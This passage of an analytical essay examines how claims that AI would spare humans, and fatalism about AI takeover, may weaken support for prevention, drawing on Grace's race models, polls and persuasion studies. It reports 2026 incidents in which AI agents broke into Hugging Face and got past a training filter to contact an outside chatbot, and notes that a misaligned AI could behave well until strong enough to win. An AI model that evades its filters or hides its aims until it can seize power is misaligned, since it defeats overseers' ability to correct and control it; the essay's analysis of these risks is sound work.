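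People may also disagree about deaths because they disagree about how much the AI would care about humans. The table keeps the loss of control at 9 units in every row, but an AI that cared a lot might let humans shape a large part of the future as well as keep them alive. If it gave them a third of everything, the loss of control might fall from 9 units to 6, which would matter much more than the difference between 90 percent deaths and none. If it spent only a billionth of its resources on them, the loss of control would still be almost exactly 9 units.

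## The message that takeover is inevitable

The claim that AI will take over no matter what anyone does is usually implied rather than stated outright. People predict something narrower, such as that humans will lose control of AI or that AI will succeed humanity, and leave listeners to conclude that resistance is pointless.

### Musk on control

Elon Musk made a prediction of this kind in the February 2026 interview where he also argued that a curious AI would spare humans. He told Patel that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that humans' share of total intelligence would at some point fall below 1 percent. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, he said, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control over that". He said people could still give the AI the right values, or at least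 try to.

In July, Elon Musk predicted that humans will no longer be in control in ten years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He also proposed a way for rival AI labs to review each other's most advanced models, which would make little sense if the labs could not affect the outcome.

Musk expects humans to lose control to AI, but he does not think a takeover is inevitable and hopes to avoid one. A takeover happens only when a misaligned AI gains power. If an AI ran the world with the values its developers meant to give it, humans would have lost control without a takeover. Someone who hears only that humans will not be in charge could easily miss this difference.

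Musk's prediction is also conditional. He told Patel that humans would be a tiny share of all intelligence "if current trends continue", and his own company is part of those trends. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, credits him with admitting that humans would not be in control, but points out that he still plans to build superintelligence. Zvi quotes a reply from Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says humans can call for an international ban on developing superintelligence instead of just hoping it will keep them around. Bensinger accepts that a ban won't happen by default, but he says people can make one more likely by calling their elected representatives and writing op-eds, and he doesn't think they have a better option.

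### Welcoming a successor

Musk also said it would be good for intelligence to continue, ideally including human intelligence. He called himself very pro-human and said he wants people to be at least "along for the ride". Zvi doesn't quite call him a successionist, meaning someone who is content for AI to replace humanity, because Musk would still prefer humans to survive. But Zvi doesn't think the prospect of humans not surviving upsets Musk very much.

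Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is much more enthusiastic. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports the four steps of his argument:

1. The world has no consensus about what should happen.
2. People will eventually create true intelligence.
3. It will surpass the intelligence humans have now.
4. Power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents.

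In *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA in February, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said people should therefore embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He told an audience in Singapore that the result would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, though he thought superintelligent agents were still several decades away. He does not regard AI as alien, and BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* quotes him as saying that it continues philosophers' attempt to understand the human mind.

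The step about power is open to doubt. The cleverest people don't generally run countries, and plenty of them work for someone less clever. Intelligence does seem to explain why humans have power over chimpanzees. But humans, unlike chimpanzees, have to decide whether to create something more intelligent than themselves, and if Sutton is right about the timing, they have decades to decide.

Even if all four steps are correct, they don't show that anyone should be pleased. The Sun will probably destroy Earth one day, but that doesn't make Earth's destruction good. Sutton needs a separate argument that the successors would be worth having, a question Alexander raised when he compared art-loving robots with an unconscious paperclip machine.

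In the same talk, Sutton warned against centralized control based on fear. Someone can consistently believe that AI is inevitable and that fearful governments would do a lot of harm before it arrives. But if Sutton worries that such control would delay AI, he must think people can affect how fast it arrives.

### Planning for life under AI

Other writers start by assuming AI rule and ask what it would be like. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks a superintelligent AI would very probably wipe out humanity and sees only one realistic way for anyone to survive. The AI might keep some humans as emergency caretakers, because a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse might disable its machines but leave people unharmed.

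The AI would keep as few people as it could, because each extra person would use resources and might rebel. It would also want them to be content, since people who depend on a system for their comfort will work to repair it. The essay describes a new Garden of Eden with no forbidden fruit, where nobody can imagine wanting anything else. The author expects the ban on having children freely to be the hardest part to make people accept. The author wouldn't bet on this scenario, and admits that the AI could almost certainly build better caretakers than humans.

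Some people write to the future AI directly. One letter gives it reasons to preserve humanity: it might find a use for humans later and have to recreate them, it might be in a simulation set up to test it, or it might one day meet aliens who disapproved of extermination. The essay about keeping some humans, but far fewer than are alive today, was a reply to this letter. It tells the AI that a few thousand people in a space habitat would cover most of these possibilities. In the discussion that followed, someone mentioned having written a similar letter in 2018 that declared all later letters invalid.

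People can write such letters without believing that an AI takeover is inevitable. A letter matters only if an AI takes over, but it takes only a few days to write, so even a small chance of takeover might be reason enough to write one.

### "Death with Dignity"

The best-known expression of despair about AI is a post by Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was trying to prevent the disaster. On April 1, 2022, he announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The date and the title were jokes, but most of the post was serious. He wrote that humanity was very likely doomed, because aligning a superintelligence is extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He argued that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", so people who needed an achievable goal should try to help humanity die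 with a little more dignity.

Yudkowsky still wanted them to keep trying. He defined dignity by humanity's odds of survival, so that every doubling of the odds earned one point, and anyone who gave up would earn none. He also warned that people who find the truth unbearable tend to pick an unlikely plan and act as if it will work, because otherwise everyone is doomed anyway. He thought that humanity would survive, if at all, through unexpected luck, and that only people who had kept facing the facts would be ready to use it.

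Many readers took Yudkowsky's title, "Death with Dignity", to mean something other than he intended. Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that a web search for the phrase brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but found the name depressing, and proposed "playing to your outs", a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, called outs, could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will turn up. Critics answered that a Magic player knows what is in the deck, whereas someone worried about AI may mistake a reckless plan for an out.

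Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant "all your plans will fail" talk had hurt their motivation. He was confident that the effect was real but unsure how large it was. But one reader said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, since they could no longer assume that experts were handling it. Another said it had brought them to tears. These people already cared enough about AI risk to read a long post on it, so their reactions are a poor guide to the general public's, which experiments can measure.

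Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, did not give up. It said in a 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research from then on.

### How much pessimism makes effort pointless

Lowering the risk of takeover by five percentage points does as much good when the risk is 90 percent as when it is 10 percent, but a fatalist might reply that such a reduction is much harder to achieve when the situation is nearly hopeless.

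Yudkowsky's scoring method helps to test this reply. It uses the odds of avoiding a takeover, which are the probability of avoiding it divided by the probability that it happens. At a 90 percent chance of takeover, the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose alignment research has to reach some standard to succeed, and nobody knows exactly how high that standard is. If that uncertainty follows a common pattern called a logistic distribution, a given improvement in the research multiplies the odds by the same amount, whatever the odds were to begin with.

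The table shows the effect of a programme that doubled the odds, from different starting points. As in the earlier example, a takeover is a loss of 100 units and the programme costs 1 unit.

| Probability of takeover without the programme | Probability with it | Fall | Worth of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 points | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points | 16.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 points | 8.2 |
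| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 point | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 points | 0.1 |

Someone who puts the probability of takeover at 90 percent should value this programme more than someone who puts it at 10 percent. The programme roughly breaks even at 99 percent, and pessimism becomes a good reason to drop it only above that level.

Doubling the odds is an invented figure, and most real projects would surely raise them by less. A programme that raised the odds by a tenth would be worth about 0.9 units at 90 percent and 0.8 at 10 percent. Neither person should pay for it, and the optimist has as much reason to refuse as the pessimist.

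Yudkowsky's points can obscure how much an effort achieves. Cutting the chance of takeover from 99 to 98 percent earns about one point, and so does cutting it from 20 to 10 percent, but the second cut removes ten times as much risk. His scoring is useful when two people disagree about how likely takeover is but want to agree on whether some research helped. To decide how much to spend on that research, they still have to settle how likely takeover is.

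### Three claims in one

A fatalist needs three claims to conclude that effort is useless: people will build superintelligence, nobody will be able to control it, and nobody can slow its development. People often accept one of these and talk as if they had established all three.

A fatalist has to claim that people can neither control a superintelligent AI nor give it acceptable aims. The claim about control is not enough by itself, because Musk makes it and still hopes to shape the AI's values. Nobody has shown that both are impossible, nor has anyone shown how to do either.

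The claim that people will build superintelligence doesn't specify when. If they built it a decade later, alignment research that would otherwise have come too late might be finished. Even if the research never succeeded, a year's delay would give eight billion people one more year before a takeover. Those who care about people alive now have to weigh that year against any benefits of AI that the delay postpones.

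Much therefore depends on whether anyone can slow development. Unlike the claim about control, a claim about slowing development is about what people will do, which depends partly on what they believe about each other.

### How the belief can make itself true

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) observes that in the early 2020s, people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down. They had spent more than a decade trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but dismissed persuading people not to build a bad one as hopelessly ambitious. Grace calls this a "can't do attitude". She says that if Yudkowsky had treated alignment the same way in 2005, he would have seen the obstacles and given up, and there would be no AI safety community.

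She argues that the world slows down valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists agreed on a moratorium on some early genetic engineering experiments. Hardly any country has pursued cloning humans or genetically modifying babies, even without an explicit agreement, and a scientist who edited the genes of babies in China went to prison. Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

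These examples are good evidence against the idea that people always build whatever would be useful, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A government can forbid something new with little immediate disruption, but taking away something businesses already rely on is much harder, as the slow retreat from fossil fuels has shown. Many businesses now rely on AI, though not on superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

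The usual reply to any proposal to slow down is that somebody else will go ahead. In a passage that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky writes that if the leading developer held back, five others would be able to destroy the world two years later. She answers with a series of simple games between two sides that can each build a powerful AI or hold back. In the version closest to the real situation, building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed and both sides lose 10. If the world survives and only one side has built, that side takes 10 from the other. Each side can then expect the following:

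| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Holding back is the better choice for a side that expects the other to hold back (0 rather than −1), but building is better if it expects the other to build (−6 rather than −10). Both sides would be much better off if neither built, but each will build if it believes the other will, and both beliefs will then turn out to be correct.

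They don't have to be sure that the other side will build. With these numbers, building becomes the better choice once they put the chance of that above one in five. A message that nobody can stop AI could therefore start a race even if no one fully believes it.

Each side's best choice also depends on the chance of destruction. Regardless of what the other does, each side does best to build if that chance is below 45 percent, which is an ordinary arms race, and to hold back if it is above 90 percent. A survival claim could also affect this choice, because a government that expected its people to live comfortably through a takeover would see less to lose by racing.

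Grace made up the payoffs, and real developers can do things the players can't, such as talk to each other, inspect each other's work or spend more on safety. In another of her models, a side that faces a reckless opponent should still put everything into safety, because the opponent can use some of that research. She claims only that these models make it far from obvious that anyone should race.

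Believing that takeover is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling without a race, because people don't campaign for laws they assume will fail. Grace suspects that many people dismiss as worthless any delay that can't last forever and any regulation that would miss some dangerous projects. They also tend to picture a slowdown as either sabotage or a perfect world treaty. She points out that societies don't need a treaty to avoid eating sand, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If building a superintelligence would probably kill its builders, making that widely known might do much to stop people from building one.

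Grace says she could go either way on whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term would be a good idea, although her guess is yes. One worry is that slower progress in the United States would let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. She replies that if fear of China is all that stops the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so.

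### The pauses of 2026

Since then, AI companies have partly tested the claim that nobody can slow AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28.

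On September 20, another OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that the company would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the decision to earlier incidents and reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

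OpenAI stopped despite strong commercial reasons to carry on, so developers can evidently pause. That does not mean they can prevent a takeover. OpenAI stopped because people noticed that its agents had done something alarming, but a misaligned AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would give nobody a reason to stop. A pause also lowers the probability of takeover only if somebody uses the time to make the next system safer, and a pause by one company does not stop the others.

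Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up that last problem on September 12 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on how fast it moves, and for international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed about the need to pace development and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

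In 2022, Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence. Three such leaders have now publicly agreed with at least the general idea. Anthropic unilaterally promised to let in evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but that promise did not commit either company to a slower pace.

Other events of 2026 support the fatalist's view. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A player in Grace's game would do the same after concluding that the other side will build. Anthropic's chief executive is now asking for the coordination that would make a different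 choice sensible.

A law could provide that coordination because it would bind every company in a country at once, so none would have to guess what its rivals would do. President Trump has so far refused, promising on September 29 never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. He and six technology companies signed an accord on safety controls that day, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. His refusal makes an American slowdown less likely while he is in office, but it is poor evidence that no president could slow AI.

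## What experiments and polls show about support for prevention

In theory, survival claims lower support for prevention by making a takeover seem less bad, and fatalism lowers it by making effort seem useless. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment or poll in which they told people that AI would keep humans as pets or trade with them, or that takeover is inevitable, and then measured their support for prevention. The known evidence is indirect and comes mostly from studies of frightening and hopeful messages, and from polls on what people want governments to do about AI.

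A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a claim that superintelligent AI would keep humans around, a fatalistic message, or an unrelated article. They would then ask everyone how bad an AI takeover would be, whether anything could prevent it, and which policies they supported. A poll can't replace this test because it can't show which belief came first. Someone who already dislikes regulation may find it convenient to believe that AI will be kind or that nobody can stop it.

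### Fear and efficacy

Psychologists have long tried to explain why a frightening message moves some people to act and leads others to look away. An early answer was that moderate fear works best, because mild fear gives people too little reason to act and severe fear makes them defensive. A later theory, the Extended Parallel Process Model, also takes account of what people think they can do about the danger. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, describe both theories to explain how people react to climate change.

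In the later model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the danger is. If it seems slight, they ignore the warning. If it seems serious, they then judge whether they can do anything to avert it. Those who see a way to avert it accept the warning and deal with the danger, while those who see none deal with their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

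| | Thinks something would work | Thinks nothing would work |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks the danger is serious** | Accepts the warning and supports prevention | Avoids the subject or dismisses the warning |
| **Thinks the danger is slight** | Ignores the warning | Ignores the warning |

A survival claim would move people from the top row to the bottom row, and a fatalistic message would move them from the left column to the right. Either move would take them out of the only box in which people support prevention.

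The model also predicts that a frightened person who sees no way out may come to deny the danger altogether. Multiplying risk by loss doesn't predict this, because a fatalist who only did the arithmetic would still believe the danger was enormous. If the model is right, fatalism could make survival claims more appealing, since believing that AI will be kind is one way to stop being afraid of it. This is a guess based on the theory, and nobody seems to have tested it.

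Some people may doubt that a law or treaty would work. Others may think it would work but see no way for someone like them to bring it about. They could tell a pollster that they support a ban on superintelligence and still never write to a politician about it.

The two theories imply different ways to warn the public about AI takeover. If strong fear is itself the problem, the warning should be milder. If the problem is fear without a remedy, the warning can be as alarming as the facts justify, provided it also tells people what would help.

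### An experiment with frightening and hopeful articles

Johanna, who described her Oxford master's dissertation on the Effective Altruism Forum, came closest to testing these ideas on AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to be in a control group. All three said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either because bad people used them or because they got out of control. The fear article dealt only with the risks, the hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and ended with hope.

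The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9 percent of people who read the fear article rated existential risk from AI at 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who rated it at 1 was a third of the control group's. The effect might have been larger if readers hadn't found the fear article less credible than the others.

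She also asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support. Average support was highest for the hope article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them. An automatic summary under her post nevertheless says that a more hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

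People who felt more fear were more likely to support the agency, whichever article they had read. The hope article seems to have made up for being less frightening partly because its readers thought regulation would work better, as the theory of fear and efficacy predicts.

The hope article reassured people by describing work that was reducing the danger, which gave them a reason to support such work. People who believe a survival claim, however, expect to be all right even if the work fails. Her results don't suggest that this kind of reassurance would leave support for regulation intact.

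When she asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, the fear article had the strongest effect. People who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause. This is the closest her study comes to evidence that comfort weakens support for prevention. It makes some sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want AI companies to stop. It also suggests that the effect of a reassuring message may depend on the policy. Hope might have little effect on support for a regulator but reduce support for a pause more.

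The fear article's results also count against the idea that fear without a remedy makes people turn away. The article offered no remedy, but it raised support for both regulation and a pause, and it made readers slightly more likely to say they would look for more information and talk about the risks. The survey questions may explain part of this, because people who are asked whether they would support a new agency learn that governments could do something. The article's low credibility could also mean that some readers dismissed what frightened them. None of the articles claimed that a catastrophe was unavoidable, so the experiment can't show how people would have reacted to that claim.

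Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with some caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had only a summer to write it. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and found it hard to choose the right statistical analysis. A commenter pointed out that, with only one article for each emotion, the articles might have had different effects for reasons other than tone, such as how well they were written or which facts they included.

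Another reason the finding about efficacy is weaker than the comparison between the articles is that she randomly assigned the articles, but not the belief that regulation would work. People who already favored regulation may have been more willing to call it effective. With about 300 people in each group, she could also have missed a fairly small but real difference among the three articles.

### Fear and dread about the climate

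Gradidge and colleagues asked 418 people in Britain how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, and how much they supported nine climate policies, such as higher taxes on airlines and more public transport. People who felt more fear tended to support the policies more, and people who felt more dread tended to support them less. None of the other eight emotions clearly predicted support.

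These differences were small. Total support for the nine policies was scored out of 900. If their other emotions were the same, people who rated their fear 10 points higher scored about 11 points higher on average, while those who rated their dread 10 points higher scored about 14 points lower. Someone who rated both 10 points higher would therefore score about 3 points lower. The ten emotions and gender together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in support.

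The press release *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026) makes the result sound more relevant to fatalism than it is. It describes dread as an overwhelming fear "accompanied by a sense of inevitability" and mentions the researchers' suggestion that dread may leave people feeling powerless. But participants only rated the word "dread", and nobody asked whether they thought disaster was inevitable. If they had reported feeling that way, the study would be fairly good evidence that fatalism goes with lower support for policy.

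Participants did rate how helpless they felt, which seems closer to fatalism. Those who felt more helpless supported the policies slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. So the study offers little evidence that feeling helpless makes people oppose climate policy.

There are other reasons not to rely on this finding. The researchers measured how people felt in general at the end of a survey, not how they felt about the climate, so a person's dread may have come from an illness or a debt. They also had no specific hypotheses and compared ten emotions with three outcomes. Of those thirty comparisons, one or two would probably be statistically significant by chance. Because the researchers didn't induce fear or dread, they can't tell whether either emotion changed anyone's mind, and they say an experiment should come next.

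The researchers also gave participants a chance to help the environment by doing a deliberately tedious task. Participants could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers would have one tree planted for each page completed, up to eight. Neither fear nor dread clearly predicted how many pages people completed, although both had predicted which policies they said they supported.

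### Which warnings people respond to

The claim that superintelligent AI would keep humans around can weaken support for regulation only where that support comes from fear of a takeover, and much of the public's support seems to come from other concerns.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of a catastrophe, but people remained much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. The headlines did not distract them from those problems, although some critics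 of talk about extinction had feared they would.

These results measure worry, not support for any policy. They do suggest that someone persuaded by a survival claim to stop fearing a takeover could still worry about losing their job to AI and want the government to step in.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

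Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds placed them fourth out of six. Trippenbach and his co-authors, who want to mobilize the public on AI, conclude that campaigners should not build a popular movement around extinction.

People had to rank the messages, so the method can't show whether any of them works. Even if all 18 had made people much keener to sign a petition, one theme would still have come last. There was also no control group, and nobody had to sign anything. Johanna's articles about catastrophic risk did raise support for regulation compared with a control group. The two results are compatible, because a warning about takeover may persuade people, but less than a warning about their jobs does.

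Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about existential risk did poorly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how fast exponential growth will go, and they find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations applies to AI. The first also fits poorly with their own data, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, even though such weapons also remind people of death.

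They hope that anger about present harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They accept that it might lead only to something like parental controls on chatbots. This matters because people who support regulating AI don't always support preventing a takeover. A claim that humans would survive could weaken support for preventing a takeover while barely affecting support for regulation.

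Reassuring people about jobs might reduce overall support for regulation more than reassuring them about survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that concern about jobs is especially common among those who want the government to restrict AI. This is only a correlation, but if worry about jobs causes much of that support, Smith's argument that most people could keep well-paid work might reassure them more than Musk's argument that a curious AI would find humans interesting.

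People who attend an event about extinction can react quite differently from people in a general survey. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterward, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent, and 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

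So a large group of people can think disaster is more likely than not and still want to prevent it. They are not necessarily fatalists, because the question was about what would happen if development continued unhindered.

The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey report. The question also combined extinction with severe disempowerment, so the answers can't show how the audience would have reacted to being told that AI would take over but that they would survive.

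### What Americans say they want

Recent American polls show a lot of support for regulating AI and slowing it down. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent at about the right speed and 8 percent too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

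Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about growing the economy. People can call all of these important without saying which they would sacrifice for another, so the figure shows that hardly anyone is indifferent to losing control but doesn't measure how much they would give up to keep it.

The CBS News poll asked 2,051 adults about some of these trade-offs in September 2026. Most wanted AI development to slow down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Yet most also said the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A voter might reconcile these views by wanting both countries to slow down together, but a politician could cite the same poll to support either a pause or a race.

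Views on regulation have been fairly steady. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 percent of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI in February and March, and 68 percent thought so in June and July. Most respondents took part in both surveys. The increase was too small to rule out chance, and only 8 percent thought the government had done too much. In the second survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said too little. Opinion about AI can evidently change quickly, at least on local projects, since opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same four months.

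Few polls cover superintelligence itself. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The institute briefly described the technology to respondents before asking about it, and those descriptions and the answer choices may have affected the results.

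The same survey suggests that survival claims might only partly reassure people. When respondents rated reasons for not developing advanced AI, the most popular were about human extinction or enfeeblement and about power ending up in too few hands. A survival claim addresses only the worry about extinction, and a human kept as a pet would still be severely enfeebled. The institute also cites a YouGov poll from March 2025, in which 37 percent of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race and 74 percent were concerned that it could concentrate power in technology companies. If people in general care that much about who holds power, learning that they would survive a takeover shouldn't reassure them very much, though it might if they took the claim to mean that life would go on much as before.

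### Whether people think AI can be stopped

Polls on fatalism are harder to find than polls on regulation. In the Future of Life Institute survey, around half of participants expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards", while 73 percent wanted slow, heavily regulated development. If exactly half expected few safeguards, at least 23 percent of participants wanted slow development but expected fast development.

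Those people were pessimistic about what would happen but still supported something better. They may not have been fatalists, though, since a person can expect a government to do nothing and still believe it could do a lot.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey in which 1,100 people rated how much they expected various developments within ten years. Zero was neutral, and positive numbers meant they expected the development. Humans losing control of AI averaged 18, so people leaned slightly toward expecting it. They were far surer that criminals would misuse AI, which averaged 68. They also saw losing control as very risky and clearly bad. The survey had no question about whether anyone could prevent that loss of control.

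Of the 1,787 readers who had answered a Live Science poll on whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence, 46 percent said that people must stop developing AI now, and another 30 percent wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. Yet Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* is headlined with the claim that readers believe it is too late to stop the progress of AI. Such a headline can make the public sound more fatalistic than it is. The poll's respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, and some may well have thought that stopping AI was both necessary and impossible.

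In interviews, some people sound resigned. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who worries about self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI and that "It's going to evolve." Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected a common reason for resignation, that other countries are building AI. The Los Angeles Times quotes her objecting to the attitude of "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

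Theusch may not be unusual. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on focus groups and surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. They report that people saw AI as something that happens to them, and they think this makes people feel aggrieved. Aggrieved people may protest or give up, so it is hard to say how this affects support for prevention.

Fatalism among a few politicians could matter more than fatalism among the public. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, describes how industry witnesses often spoke as if AI development were unavoidable. It argues that Senator Richard Blumenthal applied the same belief when he called attempts to pause AI unfeasible. It also suggests that this belief made a legislator's job easier in some ways, since there is little point in supporting or opposing something that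 will happen regardless.

This is the closest evidence that a fatalistic message affects policy decisions, but it relies on an interpretation of what people said. It can't show that Blumenthal would have supported a pause if the witnesses had spoken differently. He may instead have concluded that a pause couldn't happen because he saw that it lacked support in Congress. And a senator who thinks a pause is hopeless can still vote for safety tests.

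### From opinions to action

Even a well-run test of these messages might measure the wrong kind of support. Telling a pollster that you support regulation takes no effort, but passing a law usually requires people who will do more than that. When Trippenbach and colleagues compared AI with other public problems, people ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI chatbots tried to change people's attitudes and to get them to do things such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The chatbots had sizable effects on what people did, but there was no sign that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behavior. The researchers also tested eight ways of persuading people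 to act, and all eight worked better at this than the method that was best at changing attitudes.

If this also holds for written messages about AI takeover, Johanna's results are weak evidence of how many of her readers would have signed a petition for a pause, because an article that barely changed anyone's opinion might still have led people to sign.

The effects of a single message may not last either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effects of persuasion faded substantially within months, whether the persuader was a person or an AI, and that an effect on donations was no longer detectable at the follow-up. This makes it less likely that one article about friendly superintelligence would permanently change someone's view. But people who follow the news about AI hear survival claims and fatalistic predictions repeatedly, often from famous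 people, and an experiment with one message can't measure the effect of that repetition.

Fatalism might also do most of its damage by discouraging political action, which polls about regulation don't measure. Someone who thinks that nothing will stop AI has no reason to change their answer when a pollster asks whether the government should regulate it, but they may never write to their representative, give money or go to a meeting. To test whether a fatalistic message has this effect, researchers would have to show it to people, then offer them a real petition or a real chance to donate and count how many accept.

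## Whether planning for life after a takeover weakens prevention

Some people who want to prevent an AI takeover also work on limiting the damage if prevention fails. Critics could object that this work makes prevention look less urgent or less likely to succeed.

### Proposals for a less harmful takeover

Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, lists backup plans for misaligned AI in *Project Ideas* (2024). The author hopes developers will build AI that does what they intend. But if they fail and an AI seizes power, some misaligned AIs would be much worse than others, and developers might still be able to influence which kind they get.

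One proposal is to make AI less likely to be spiteful, that is, to value frustrating what others want. AI might become spiteful if developers trained it only on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Researchers could test this by comparing AIs trained only on such games with AIs also trained on games that reward cooperation.

Another approach is to build AI that values each additional star or galaxy less than the one before. Such an AI would have less reason to risk a war to get everything, so humans might be able to reach a settlement with it if they still had some chance of winning.

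The most ambitious proposal is to make AI care enough about humans to give them "a small utopia" instead of killing them, even if it used most of the universe for its own purposes. Developers could try to train it to care this much. They could also treat AIs well, in the hope that an AI with some sense of justice would treat humans well in return.

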